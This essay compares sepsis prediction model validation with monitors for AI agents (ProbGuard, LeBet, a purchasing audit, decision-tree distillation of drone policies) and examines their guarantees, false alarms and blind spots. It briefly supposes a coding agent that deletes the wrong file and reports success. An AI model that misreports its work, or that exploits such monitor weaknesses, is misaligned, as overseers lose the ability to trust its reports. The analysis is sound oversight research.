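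The point about thresholds is fair for false alarms, but a higher threshold would have caught fewer than 33% of the cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a real potential benefit, but the Michigan study was not an impact analysis, so it did not test whether staff would have found them among nearly 7,000 alerts.

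The best evidence of benefit is a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that result open to serious bias in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Cull and colleagues identified patients through billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis also diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if care stays the same.

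The model's performance varied at other hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

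### How a model gains accuracy from doctors' suspicions

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, a lactate measurement, antibiotics and fluids. These orders go into the patient's record, which the model uses to calculate its next score. The score may then rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

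A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model uses a single input, whether anyone has ordered a blood culture, and doctors order one for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. A random patient with sepsis then scores higher than a random patient without it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and ties 26% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.85, higher than anything Epic reported. But among patients with no order, the only ones a doctor needs help with, every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5.

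Kamran and colleagues looked for this effect in 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, during a period that overlapped with that of the 2021 study. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and then, in two steps, moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
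| Only before the first order for a relevant test or treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, patients with an alert had a 5% chance of sepsis, the same as patients in general, so alerts didn't help staff identify patients at higher risk. The cut-off also affects most of the patients the model is meant to help, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

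Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the record contains less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51. So more than half of Epic's fall of 0.15 might have occurred without leakage.

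The method may also have understated the performance of both models. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, whereas patients without it typically stayed for more than three days and so had far more scores from which to take the highest. That could push an AUROC below 0.5. But the comparison model was evaluated the same way and still did slightly better than Epic's.

### The same leak in a monitor for agents

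A failure predictor for a coding agent could gain accuracy in a similar way if a vendor trained it on complete logs. The logs of failed runs contain error messages, statements by the agent that it is stuck, and questions from the developer about what went wrong. A predictor that uses these signs will do well on held-out runs, but many of its correct alarms will come after the developer has noticed the problem. It may do much worse on runs where the agent deletes the wrong file and reports success, which is when the developer most needs an alarm.

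The developer's worried message is the closest match to a doctor's order. The agent's error messages are a looser match because perhaps nobody is reading them, in which case an alarm that passes them on has some value. A text search for the word "error" might provide the same value with almost no effort, so a buyer should ask how much better the predictor performs than that search.

Kamran and colleagues' test works on agents with little change. The buyer discards every score after the first error message, the first admission of trouble or the first intervention by a user, and recalculates the AUROC from the remaining scores. A second predictor, trained without those inputs, shows how much of any drop in AUROC comes from the shorter log.

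### The revised model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also changed the outcome the model predicts to sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a definition common in research that requires signs of infection and worsening organ function. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

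Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original and updated versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had retrained the updated version. The updated version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order across the health systems.

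Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, recording scores for 198,494 encounters without showing them to staff. The AUROC was 0.89, and it did not fall when the researchers discarded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. They conclude that the model performs about as well before clinicians recognise sepsis. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they discarded scores from after the first lactate order. That result deserves more weight than they give it, because lactate was the most common first order in Kamran and colleagues' data.

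False alarms remain the main weakness. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find each patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

Measured performance depends on what a researcher treats as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 stays in and around Boston. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for each true one. When they checked hour by hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated a common remedy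 for alert fatigue, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The other two teams found smaller falls when they scored predictions individually, but they used different methods and retrained models.

An agent monitor that scores every step raises the same problem. A vendor who reports that the monitor "caught 90% of failed runs" may be counting a run as caught if any one of 300 steps set off an alarm, but the overseer has to deal with each alarm separately.

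Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every doctor overlooked counts as not having it. All three tests of the new version used this definition, so their AUROCs do not measure how well the model finds such patients.

### Three views on the remedy

In an editorial published with the 2021 study, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente called for external validation of commercial models before hospitals adopt them widely. They also asked developers of complex models to publish the models' variables, settings and results, or to share code and data. A single test at an outside hospital in 2018 could have revealed the problem before the model spread and spared each hospital the work of discovering it alone.

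On this view, someone buying an agent monitor would ask the vendor for a test in which an independent team ran the unchanged monitor on agents and customers not involved in its development. The team would also have published the threshold and the definition of a failed run. Without such a test, the buyer would not switch the monitor on.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that success at one hospital is evidence about that hospital during that period. Many models depend on how staff work as well as on patients' bodies, and working habits differ between hospitals. They would question how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They want each hospital to test a model on its own past data, run it silently, adjust it, and repeat the test for as long as the model is in use. Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023),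 in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, add that a poor result in a distant population is hard to interpret because it may reflect differences between the populations rather than a fault in the model.

The 2026 results support local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could have been badly wrong. The case for local retraining is less clear, because Epic changed the algorithm, the outcome and the training data at once, and the version that Tuttle and colleagues tested without retraining had an AUROC within the range of the retrained versions.

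A buyer who followed Youssef and colleagues would run the monitor silently on the company's own agents for some weeks. People who could not see the monitor's scores would determine which runs had failed, and the buyer would then set a threshold. The buyer would repeat the test on a schedule and after any substantial change to the agent, because calibration can drift.

Local testing can miss leakage if the testers ignore timing, and it needs enough cases. At Michigan, a local test on scores from patients' whole stays would have produced an AUROC of 0.87, which would have satisfied the hospital. If 1 in 10,000 runs involves sabotage, a company with 20,000 runs a month would need more than four years to collect 100 examples. Fifty such companies could collect them in a month by pooling their data. Local tests are therefore better suited to common failures, and testing for rare ones requires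 shared evidence from many sites.

The third view appears in the title of a 2023 article by Van Calster, Steyerberg and others, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. The sepsis evaluations support it well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies of the original model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which means that almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. Even within one hospital group, Dutta and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three definitions of sepsis. A validation measures a model in one place, at one time and against one definition, and another validation may give a different result.

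External and local tests are still useful under this view, since each new result helps show how widely performance varies. But instead of writing "validated", the buyer of an agent monitor would record the version of the monitor, the version of the agent, the kinds of task, the definition of failure, the date of the test and the range of results at other companies. The buyer would also record who checks the runs once the evidence is out of date.

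## Two monitors learned from agent runs, a Markov chain and a short rule set

Two research groups have built monitors for AI agents from records of past runs, much as Epic built its sepsis model from past hospital stays. ProbGuard uses a Markov chain to estimate the chance that a run will stay safe. LeBet stops a run when a short set of rules keeps firing. Both groups prove how reliable their monitor will be if it has enough data and the agent behaves in certain regular ways. But their experiments used little data, and real agents may not behave in those ways.

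### How ProbGuard turns runs into a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, illustrate the method with a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A full description of the house at any moment would be enormous, so ProbGuard reduces it to three true-or-false statements, called predicates: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent's absence has reached the time limit. Each possible combination of true and false values is one state of the model. An expert writes the safety rule that supplies the predicates. The expert also excludes physically impossible moves between states.

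A Markov chain assigns a fixed probability to each move from one state to another. ProbGuard estimates these probabilities by counting. In the stove example, 184 recorded steps began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, and 31 of them led to the state with the stove on, so the estimate is 31/184, or about 17%.

Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any move that the records happen not to contain. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every possible move:

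P(*i* → *j*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of all moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of next states that are possible from *i*. If the stove figures are raw counts and three next states are possible, the estimate becomes 32/187, which is still about 17%. A possible move that never occurred gets 1/187, or 0.5%. The imaginary observations matter much more when data are scarce. If a state has five possible next states and the agent visited it only four times, an unsafe next state that never occurred still gets 1/9, or 11%.

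At each step of a new run, the monitor finds the current state and calculates the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe one. Let *h*ᵢ be the chance of reaching an unsafe state from state *i*. It is 1 if *i* is itself unsafe and 0 if the run has ended safely. Otherwise it is the average over the possible next states:

*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ P(*i* → *j*) · *h*ⱼ.

Suppose the stove is on and the agent is out of the kitchen. At each step, it has a 50% chance of returning and finishing safely, a 40% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. The probability *h* that it eventually exceeds the limit satisfies *h* = 0.1 + 0.4*h*, so *h* is 1/6 and the probability of staying safe is 83%. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. It would intervene here if θ were 0.9 but not if θ were 0.7, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

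ProbGuard can intervene in two ways. In the re-prompting mode, it adds a warning to the agent's input, naming the rule at risk, the current state and the move that makes the risk high. The agent still chooses its next action. In the halting mode, ProbGuard ends the run.

### Warning times in simulated driving

Wang and colleagues tested the warnings on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. Many traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light, so the researchers added a countdown to the state. They measured how long before a violation the monitor first raised an alarm in seven simulated scenarios, and how often it raised one on runs that stayed safe.

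| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives the longest warning as 38.66 seconds "at stricter thresholds". At the threshold that produced this warning, every safe run also set off an alarm, so an overseer could not use the alarm to tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Only θ = 0.3 is usable, and at that threshold the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. In one of them it came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its own calculation.

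The safe runs came from only six scenarios. If false alarms depend mainly on the scenario, seeing none in six scenarios is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 40%.

Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver at its strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in the rest. The comparison is incomplete because Wang and colleagues report false alarms only for ProbGuard.

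They describe the risk estimates as well calibrated and give the example of a left turn, where the estimated collision risk rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. The estimate moves in the right direction, but they do not compare it with how often collisions actually followed, so its calibration is unknown.

### Re-prompting and halting a household agent

The agent in the second experiment was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. It carried out simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of tasks with safety rules. Wang and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task from 30 runs, then compared the agent's behaviour with and without the monitor.

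| Mode | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | | |
| Halting, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| Halting, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Halting, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Halting, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompting, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. The strictest halting mode reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, mostly because it stopped nearly everything.

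The halting results also give a rough idea of how well the chain distinguishes bad runs from good ones. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to 100, so each run seems to have either broken a rule or completed its task. If so, the fall in unsafe runs is the monitor's sensitivity and the fall in completed tasks is its false-alarm rate. Plotting the four halting thresholds and joining the points gives an AUROC of about 0.63, the same as the original Epic model had in the 2021 Michigan study.

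Re-prompting did much better than this weak discrimination would suggest. At θ = 0.9, the halting mode stopped about four in five of the runs that would have succeeded. At the same threshold, the re-prompting mode must therefore have sent warnings in most runs, good and bad. Some of its benefit may come from reminding the agent of the safety rule, regardless of the estimated risk. A comparison group that received the same reminder at random moments would show how much the prediction adds.

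### What ProbGuard's guarantee requires

ProbGuard's theorem is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimated chance of staying safe is within ε of the true one. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so an estimate of 85% would mean a true value between 75% and 95%, and this range would be wrong for at most one in twenty sets of training runs.

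The guarantee holds once the agent has visited every state often enough. The number of visits to state *i* must be at least

*n*ᵢ ≥ (1.1·*B*)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2*S*/δ) · [1/4 − (*m* − 2ε/3)²].

*S* is the number of states, and *m* is the furthest that any observed frequency of a move from state *i* lies from 1/2. *B* is the conditioning number, which measures how much small errors in the probabilities of single moves grow when the chain combines those probabilities into a long-run probability.

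In the stove example, with four states and two observed next states, *m* is 0.33 and everything after the first factor comes to about 183. If errors do not grow (*B* = 1), the state needs 221 visits, more than the 184 it had. If *B* is 10, it needs about 22,000. States that the agent rarely enters must meet the same kind of condition, and they are often the dangerous ones.

For the household tasks, *B* ranged from 1 to 481, and certification would have taken between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In driving, *B* was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore went back to plain counting for the driving chains. This needs 185 to 1,016 runs, but it gives a narrower guarantee, which covers only the safety probability that the monitor checks. The chain also again gives zero probability to any move absent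 from the records.

The experiments used 30 runs per task or driving scenario. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is well below what certification requires and say they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful anyway. By the 3/*n* bound from the C-spine studies, a type of accident that never appears in 30 runs could still occur in nearly 10% of all runs.

The theorem also assumes that the simplified behaviour is a Markov chain, meaning that the next move depends only on the current state and not on what happened earlier. Collecting more runs would not remove this weakness. The stove example probably breaks the assumption. An agent that has been out of the kitchen for one minute and an agent that has been out for nine are in the same state, because for both the stove is on, the agent is away and the limit has not passed. The chain gives them the same risk, even though the second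 agent is closer to a violation.

A language-model agent also chooses its actions based on the whole history of its run. One agent may have just accepted a long errand while another is already on its way back, and the three predicates don't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such errors. A chain learned from a million runs would estimate the average behaviour of these agents very precisely but could still be wrong about each of them.

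An overseer can test the assumption by grouping visits to a state according to what came before. If agents that have just entered the "away" state and agents that have been in it for many steps go on to break the rule at clearly different rates, the state leaves out information that helps predict violations. Adding a predicate such as "away for more than five minutes" would help, but each new predicate can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state from the same runs.

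### LeBet's rules

In *Learn then Bet* (LeBet), Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and Yale built a monitor for a coding agent. The monitor is meant to save computing time by stopping runs that will fail. The agent ran on Ministral 3 8B, a small model, and fixed few of the 300 real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite.

Of all the surrogates for agents, the short rule set is closest in form to a clinical rule. It is a list of rules, each with one or more conditions, and the monitor fires when every condition in at least one rule is true (an "OR of ANDs"). The Canadian C-Spine Rule has the same structure. A patient needs imaging if they have a high-risk factor, *or* if all five low-risk factors are absent, *or* if they cannot turn their head.

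Chen and colleagues used a language model to propose conditions, then varied their thresholds and time windows to produce 5,356 candidates. They ran a computer search over combinations of these on 180 of the runs to find rules that fired much more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The selected monitor has seven rules built from ten conditions. One fires when the agent has repeated failed actions at least eight times in the last 50 steps. Another fires when the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps earlier.

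Anyone can read these rules, but some look odd. One requires fewer than 32 repeated failed actions so far *and* fewer than two repeated actions of any kind in the first 50 steps. A run with almost no repetition therefore triggers it, though such a run sounds healthy. The rule may reflect a real pattern in how this agent fails, or a coincidence in the data. Coincidences are likely with so many candidates and only 34 successes among the 180 training runs. The C-spine researchers, by comparison, chose from 20 findings and had data on 151 injuries.

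### How the evidence builds up

LeBet adds up evidence in the form of a bet, so a single firing does not stop the run. This avoids the false alarms that build up when a monitor checks every step. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-step runs.

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at every step that the rules will fire. The odds are fair if the rules fire in a share *p*₀ of steps, called the reference level. After *t* steps, the gambler's money is

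*E*ₜ = the product, over steps 1 to *t*, of e^(λ*X*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀e^λ),

where *X* is 1 if the rules fire at that step and 0 if they do not. The stake, λ, sets how much the gambler risks.

If *p*₀ = 0.2 and e^λ = 4, the denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so each firing multiplies the money by 4/1.6 = 2.5 and each silent step multiplies it by 1/1.6 = 0.625. With a limit of 10, two firings in a row give 6.25, which is below the limit. Three give 15.6, which crosses it, and the monitor stops the run if monitoring has begun. Three firings and one silent step give 9.8, just below the limit.

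If the rules fire in 20% of steps, each step multiplies the gambler's money by an average of 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the money does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however long the run. A limit of 100 would reduce this to 1 in 100. The bound covers the whole run, so the monitor can check at every step without raising the chance of a false alarm above this bound.

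The experiment used a reference level of 0.78, a stake of about 0.328 and a limit of 100. The reference level had to be high because the rules also fire during much of a typical successful run. Each firing multiplies the evidence by only 1.066, while each step without a firing multiplies it by 0.768, which cancels about four firings. The monitor counts evidence from the first step and may stop a run from step 50 onward, but even if the rules fire at every step, the evidence doesn't reach the limit until step 73.

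### What LeBet saved

Chen and colleagues tested the finished monitor on the other 120 runs. They had recorded each run to its end, so they knew which of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

| | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 29 | 69 |
| Would have succeeded | 3 | 19 |

Stopping the 32 runs saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which largely determine its cost. Of the runs that continued, 21.59% succeeded, compared with 18.33% of all runs. The monitor caught 30% of the failures. The search was set up to find rules that fired persistently in only about 40% of failed runs, to reduce false alarms.

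The false-positive rate was 13.64%, but that is only 3 of 22 successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%. On the training runs, the rate was 2.94% (1 of 34). The difference could come from overfitting or from chance.

The monitor may not be able to distinguish failures from successes on new runs. Stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would also have stopped three or fewer successful ones about one time in ten. The monitor saves tokens either way, but Chen and colleagues compare it only with letting every run finish. Many teams already simply limit the number of steps, which would also save tokens, and a buyer would want to know how much better LeBet does than that.

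Of the stopped runs, 91% were true failures, a less impressive figure given that 82% of all runs failed. If the monitor kept the same error rates with an agent that fails half the time, 68% of its stops would be correct. With an agent that fails one time in ten, 19% would be correct.

Chen and colleagues describe two runs that show why the errors occur. In one, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file and never fixed the bug. In the other, it set the correct file permissions at step 19 and then spent many more steps testing and searching the documentation. The rules fired at every step of both runs, so the evidence was identical and the monitor stopped both at step 73. The odd rule about low repetition was one of the two that kept firing in the successful run.

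### Exchangeability and LeBet's guarantee

LeBet's theorem limits the chance of a wrong stop and the chance of a missed failure on the next run. Chen and colleagues checked the proof by computer. The theorem's main assumption is that runs are exchangeable, meaning that changing the order of past and future runs would not change the probabilities. This is weaker than the common assumption that runs are independent, because exchangeable runs can be correlated.

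The assumption applies to successes and failures separately. If next month's tasks are harder and more runs fail, the guarantee can still hold, as long as successful runs resemble earlier successful runs and failed runs resemble earlier failed ones. The guarantee no longer holds if a new version of the model succeeds in a different way, for example by testing its work more often, because the rules may then fire in runs that are going well.

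The experiment could not reveal such a problem because Chen and colleagues split the 300 runs at random, as the theorem assumes, whereas next month's runs will not come from that random split.

The theorem also requires stability, meaning that leaving one run out of the training data must not change the monitor's behaviour much. This is hard to assume when a search chooses among thousands of conditions using 34 successes.

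Even when both assumptions hold, the limit of 100 guarantees a false-positive rate of 1% only if the rules never fire above the reference level in successful runs. LeBet allows up to 10% of successful training runs to exceed the level it calculates for them, so in the ideal case the 1% and 10% errors add up to 11%. With 34 successes, three runs may exceed the level, and 3 in 34 is compatible with a true share of successful runs above it of up to about 24%.

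### An audit of a purchasing process

A third design applies a Markov model before a company has an agent. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a public log of nearly 1.6 million events from 251,734 purchases by a multinational company to study which steps an agent could take alone and which should go to a person.

The dataset was large enough to measure how adding detail to the state leaves fewer examples of each case. Defining the state as only the latest activity, such as "record invoice receipt", gave 42 states. Adding the type of item, the invoice-checking rule, the amount of money and whether a person or software had acted gave 668. The share of steps that relied on a combination of state and next action with fewer than 1,000 examples rose from 3.2% to 12.5%. ProbGuard's users face the same trade-off between detail and number of examples, with 30 runs.

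The audit sends a step to a person if the log contains fewer than 50 examples of the state, if a lot of money is involved, or if the next action is too hard to predict. It measures the last of these by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the *p* are the probabilities of the possible next actions. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits.

To test the model, Pal and Bhattacharya built it from the earliest 80% of purchases and applied it to the latest 20%. A simulated agent took the most common next action in each state, and they counted an action as correct if it matched the real next action. With the entropy limit at 2 bits, the model predicted that 67.5% of the agent's own actions would be correct, and 63.7% were. The gap averaged 3.4 percentage points over all the limits they tried.

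Predictions for whole purchases were further off, and in the opposite direction. The model predicted that 40.4% of purchases would finish with no mistake by the agent, with people handling the steps sent to them, but the true figure was 49.6%. The model multiplied the probabilities of single steps as if they were independent, when correct steps tended to occur together in the same routine purchases. The error was on the cautious side here, but a model can predict single steps fairly well and still be nine points wrong about complete runs. ProbGuard's estimates are about complete runs, so they need to be checked against complete runs.

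The test measures only imitation of the company's staff, because it checks for matches with the log. An agent might find a better next step than the staff did, or make a mistake that no employee ever made, and the log contains no evidence about either.

### The stages each monitor has passed

| Monitor | Built from | Tested on | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 30 runs per task or scenario | The same tasks and scenarios | Derivation, and a simulated test of its effect |
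| LeBet | 180 runs | 120 other runs from the same benchmark | Derivation with internal validation |
| Purchasing audit | 201,387 earlier purchases | 50,347 later ones at the same company | The mildest external validation, with a simulated agent |

Wang and colleagues built new chains for each setting in which they tested ProbGuard, driving and housework. The tests show that the method can work in both settings, but they don't externally validate any one chain. An external validation would apply a chain built from one set of household tasks, unchanged, to other household tasks.

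The household experiment resembles an impact analysis because it compares outcomes with and without the monitor. It took place in a simulator, on the same tasks that the training runs came from, and with no human overseer. It also came before external validation, which medicine does first. A good result is hard to interpret when nobody has established how accurate the predictions are.

No outside team appears to have repeated the ProbGuard work. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. ProbGuard was the only probabilistic monitor in those studies. The reviewers gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each depended on one or two studies in narrow settings.

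No one has done an impact analysis of LeBet. Chen and colleagues could calculate the token savings from recorded runs because a stopped run uses no more tokens, but whether stopping helps the user depends on what happens next, such as a new attempt or a handoff to a stronger model. The monitor also needs testing on later runs and other software projects before anyone tries it on a different agent.

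Such a test would have to be much larger. Under the older guideline, a test needs 100 cases of each kind, but LeBet's had 98 failures and only 22 successes. Chen and colleagues would need about 500 successful runs to measure a false-positive rate near 14% to within three percentage points. Their agent succeeds 18% of the time, so they would need roughly 2,700 runs in all.

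## Decision trees fitted to a team of learned agents

ProbGuard and LeBet predict only whether a run will go wrong. A surrogate can instead predict every action, which lets its builders examine it in ways they can't examine the original agent. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted a decision tree to the neural network of each drone in a simulated team. They then used software to calculate how likely drones controlled by the trees are to collide.

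The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 message codes to the drones within eight cells of it. The drones learned how to move and how to use the codes, which had no preset meaning, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for captures and penalties for collisions. They learned a policy, a function that takes what a drone perceives and returns an action. The policy is a neural network, so reading it reveals little about what the drones will do.

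### Building the trees

Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs, each consisting of a drone's situation and the action the policy chose in it. They fitted the trees with CART, a standard algorithm for recursive partitioning, which is also the method used to derive the Canadian C-Spine Rule. Each tree consists of yes-or-no questions about the drone's situation, such as whether the nearest target is within 3.5 cells, and every path ends in a leaf that specifies one action.

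On 20,000 held-out pairs, the trees for a team of five drones chose the same action as the policy 97.9% of the time. Trees that used only the 14 raw numbers a drone observes matched the policy 78.2% of the time. The improvement came from 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed for the task, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range.

How closely a tree matches an agent also depends on the agent. Farooq and Iqbal trained two other kinds of team, whose drones exchange continuous signals instead of codes. These teams succeeded at the task almost as often (70% and 72%, against 74% for the team that uses codes), but trees matched only 85% and 86% of their actions. A buyer choosing between two equally capable agents might reasonably prefer the one that is easier to copy.

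### Whether 1,800 leaves is still simple

Each tree has about 1,800 leaves, and reaching one takes up to 15 questions, compared with three questions in the C-Spine Rule. When Farooq and Iqbal allowed 20 questions, the number of leaves rose to about 4,200 but fidelity rose by only 0.4 percentage points. With 10 questions, which allow at most 1,024 leaves, fidelity fell to 91.2%. Each drone has its own tree, so the five trees have about 9,000 leaves in total.

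Such a tree is too large for anyone to keep in mind all at once, but a person can follow the path to a single decision. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn such paths into sentences. Whether explanations help people is a separate question. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

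Software can work through the whole tree, because it is a finite list of comparisons between whole numbers. But a tree this large can also overfit. If the training pairs were spread evenly, each leaf would have about 56 in the smaller tree and about 24 in the larger one. By comparison, the purchasing audit in the previous section sent a step to a person when the log held fewer than 50 examples of the state. An average fidelity of 97.9% gives little information about the leaves reached in rare situations.

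### What the model checker calculated

A model checker explores every state that a model can reach and calculates the probability of an event, whereas a simulation samples only some of the possible runs. Farooq and Iqbal translated each tree into a Markov chain for a model checker called PRISM. They added randomness to the drones' starting positions and to their actions. At each leaf, the model takes the tree's action with a probability equal to that leaf's accuracy on held-out data (94% on average), and otherwise picks a different action at random. PRISM therefore checked a slightly randomized version of the trees.

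Five drones have too many joint states to check at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked them in pairs. They estimated the behaviour of the surrounding drones from another 1,000 runs and added up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. If the estimate for each pair is right, the sum is at least as large as the chance that at least one pair collides. Farooq and Iqbal put the error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points across the 21 pairs in a team of seven, more than the 1% they allow for collisions.

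The model met 16 of the 18 requirements checked, including all five that concern safety. For six of the requirements, the paper also reports results from 10,000 simulated runs of the original neural policies.

| Requirement | Limit | Model of the trees | Original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
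| Deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Team stays in contact | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not reported |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% (failed) | 48.2% |
| Drones specialise in roles | At least 75% | 68.8% (failed) | Not reported |

On the three safety requirements that have figures for both the model and the policy, the two differ by at most 0.6 points. The differences are larger than their margins of error, so they are probably real, but the policy was safer than the model in each case.

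A proof covers only the formula as written, and the results for two formulas here appear to conflict. Capturing "at least three" targets passed with a required probability of 70%, but capturing "all" targets within 200 steps failed with 43.8%. These seem to describe the same event, since there are only three targets and runs last at most 200 steps. Either the formulas differ in a way their names don't show, or one of the results is wrong.

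The 10,000 runs alone put the collision rate near 0.2%, with no assumption about how well a tree copies the policy, so it is unclear what the trees add. They would be more useful where simulation is weak, such as for accidents too rare to appear in 10,000 runs. Farooq and Iqbal point out that a user can also recalculate the risks for other starting positions, for example when the drones start close together, without fitting new trees. But in both cases nobody would have checked the policy directly, and a tree may act differently from the policy on kinds of input missing from its training data.

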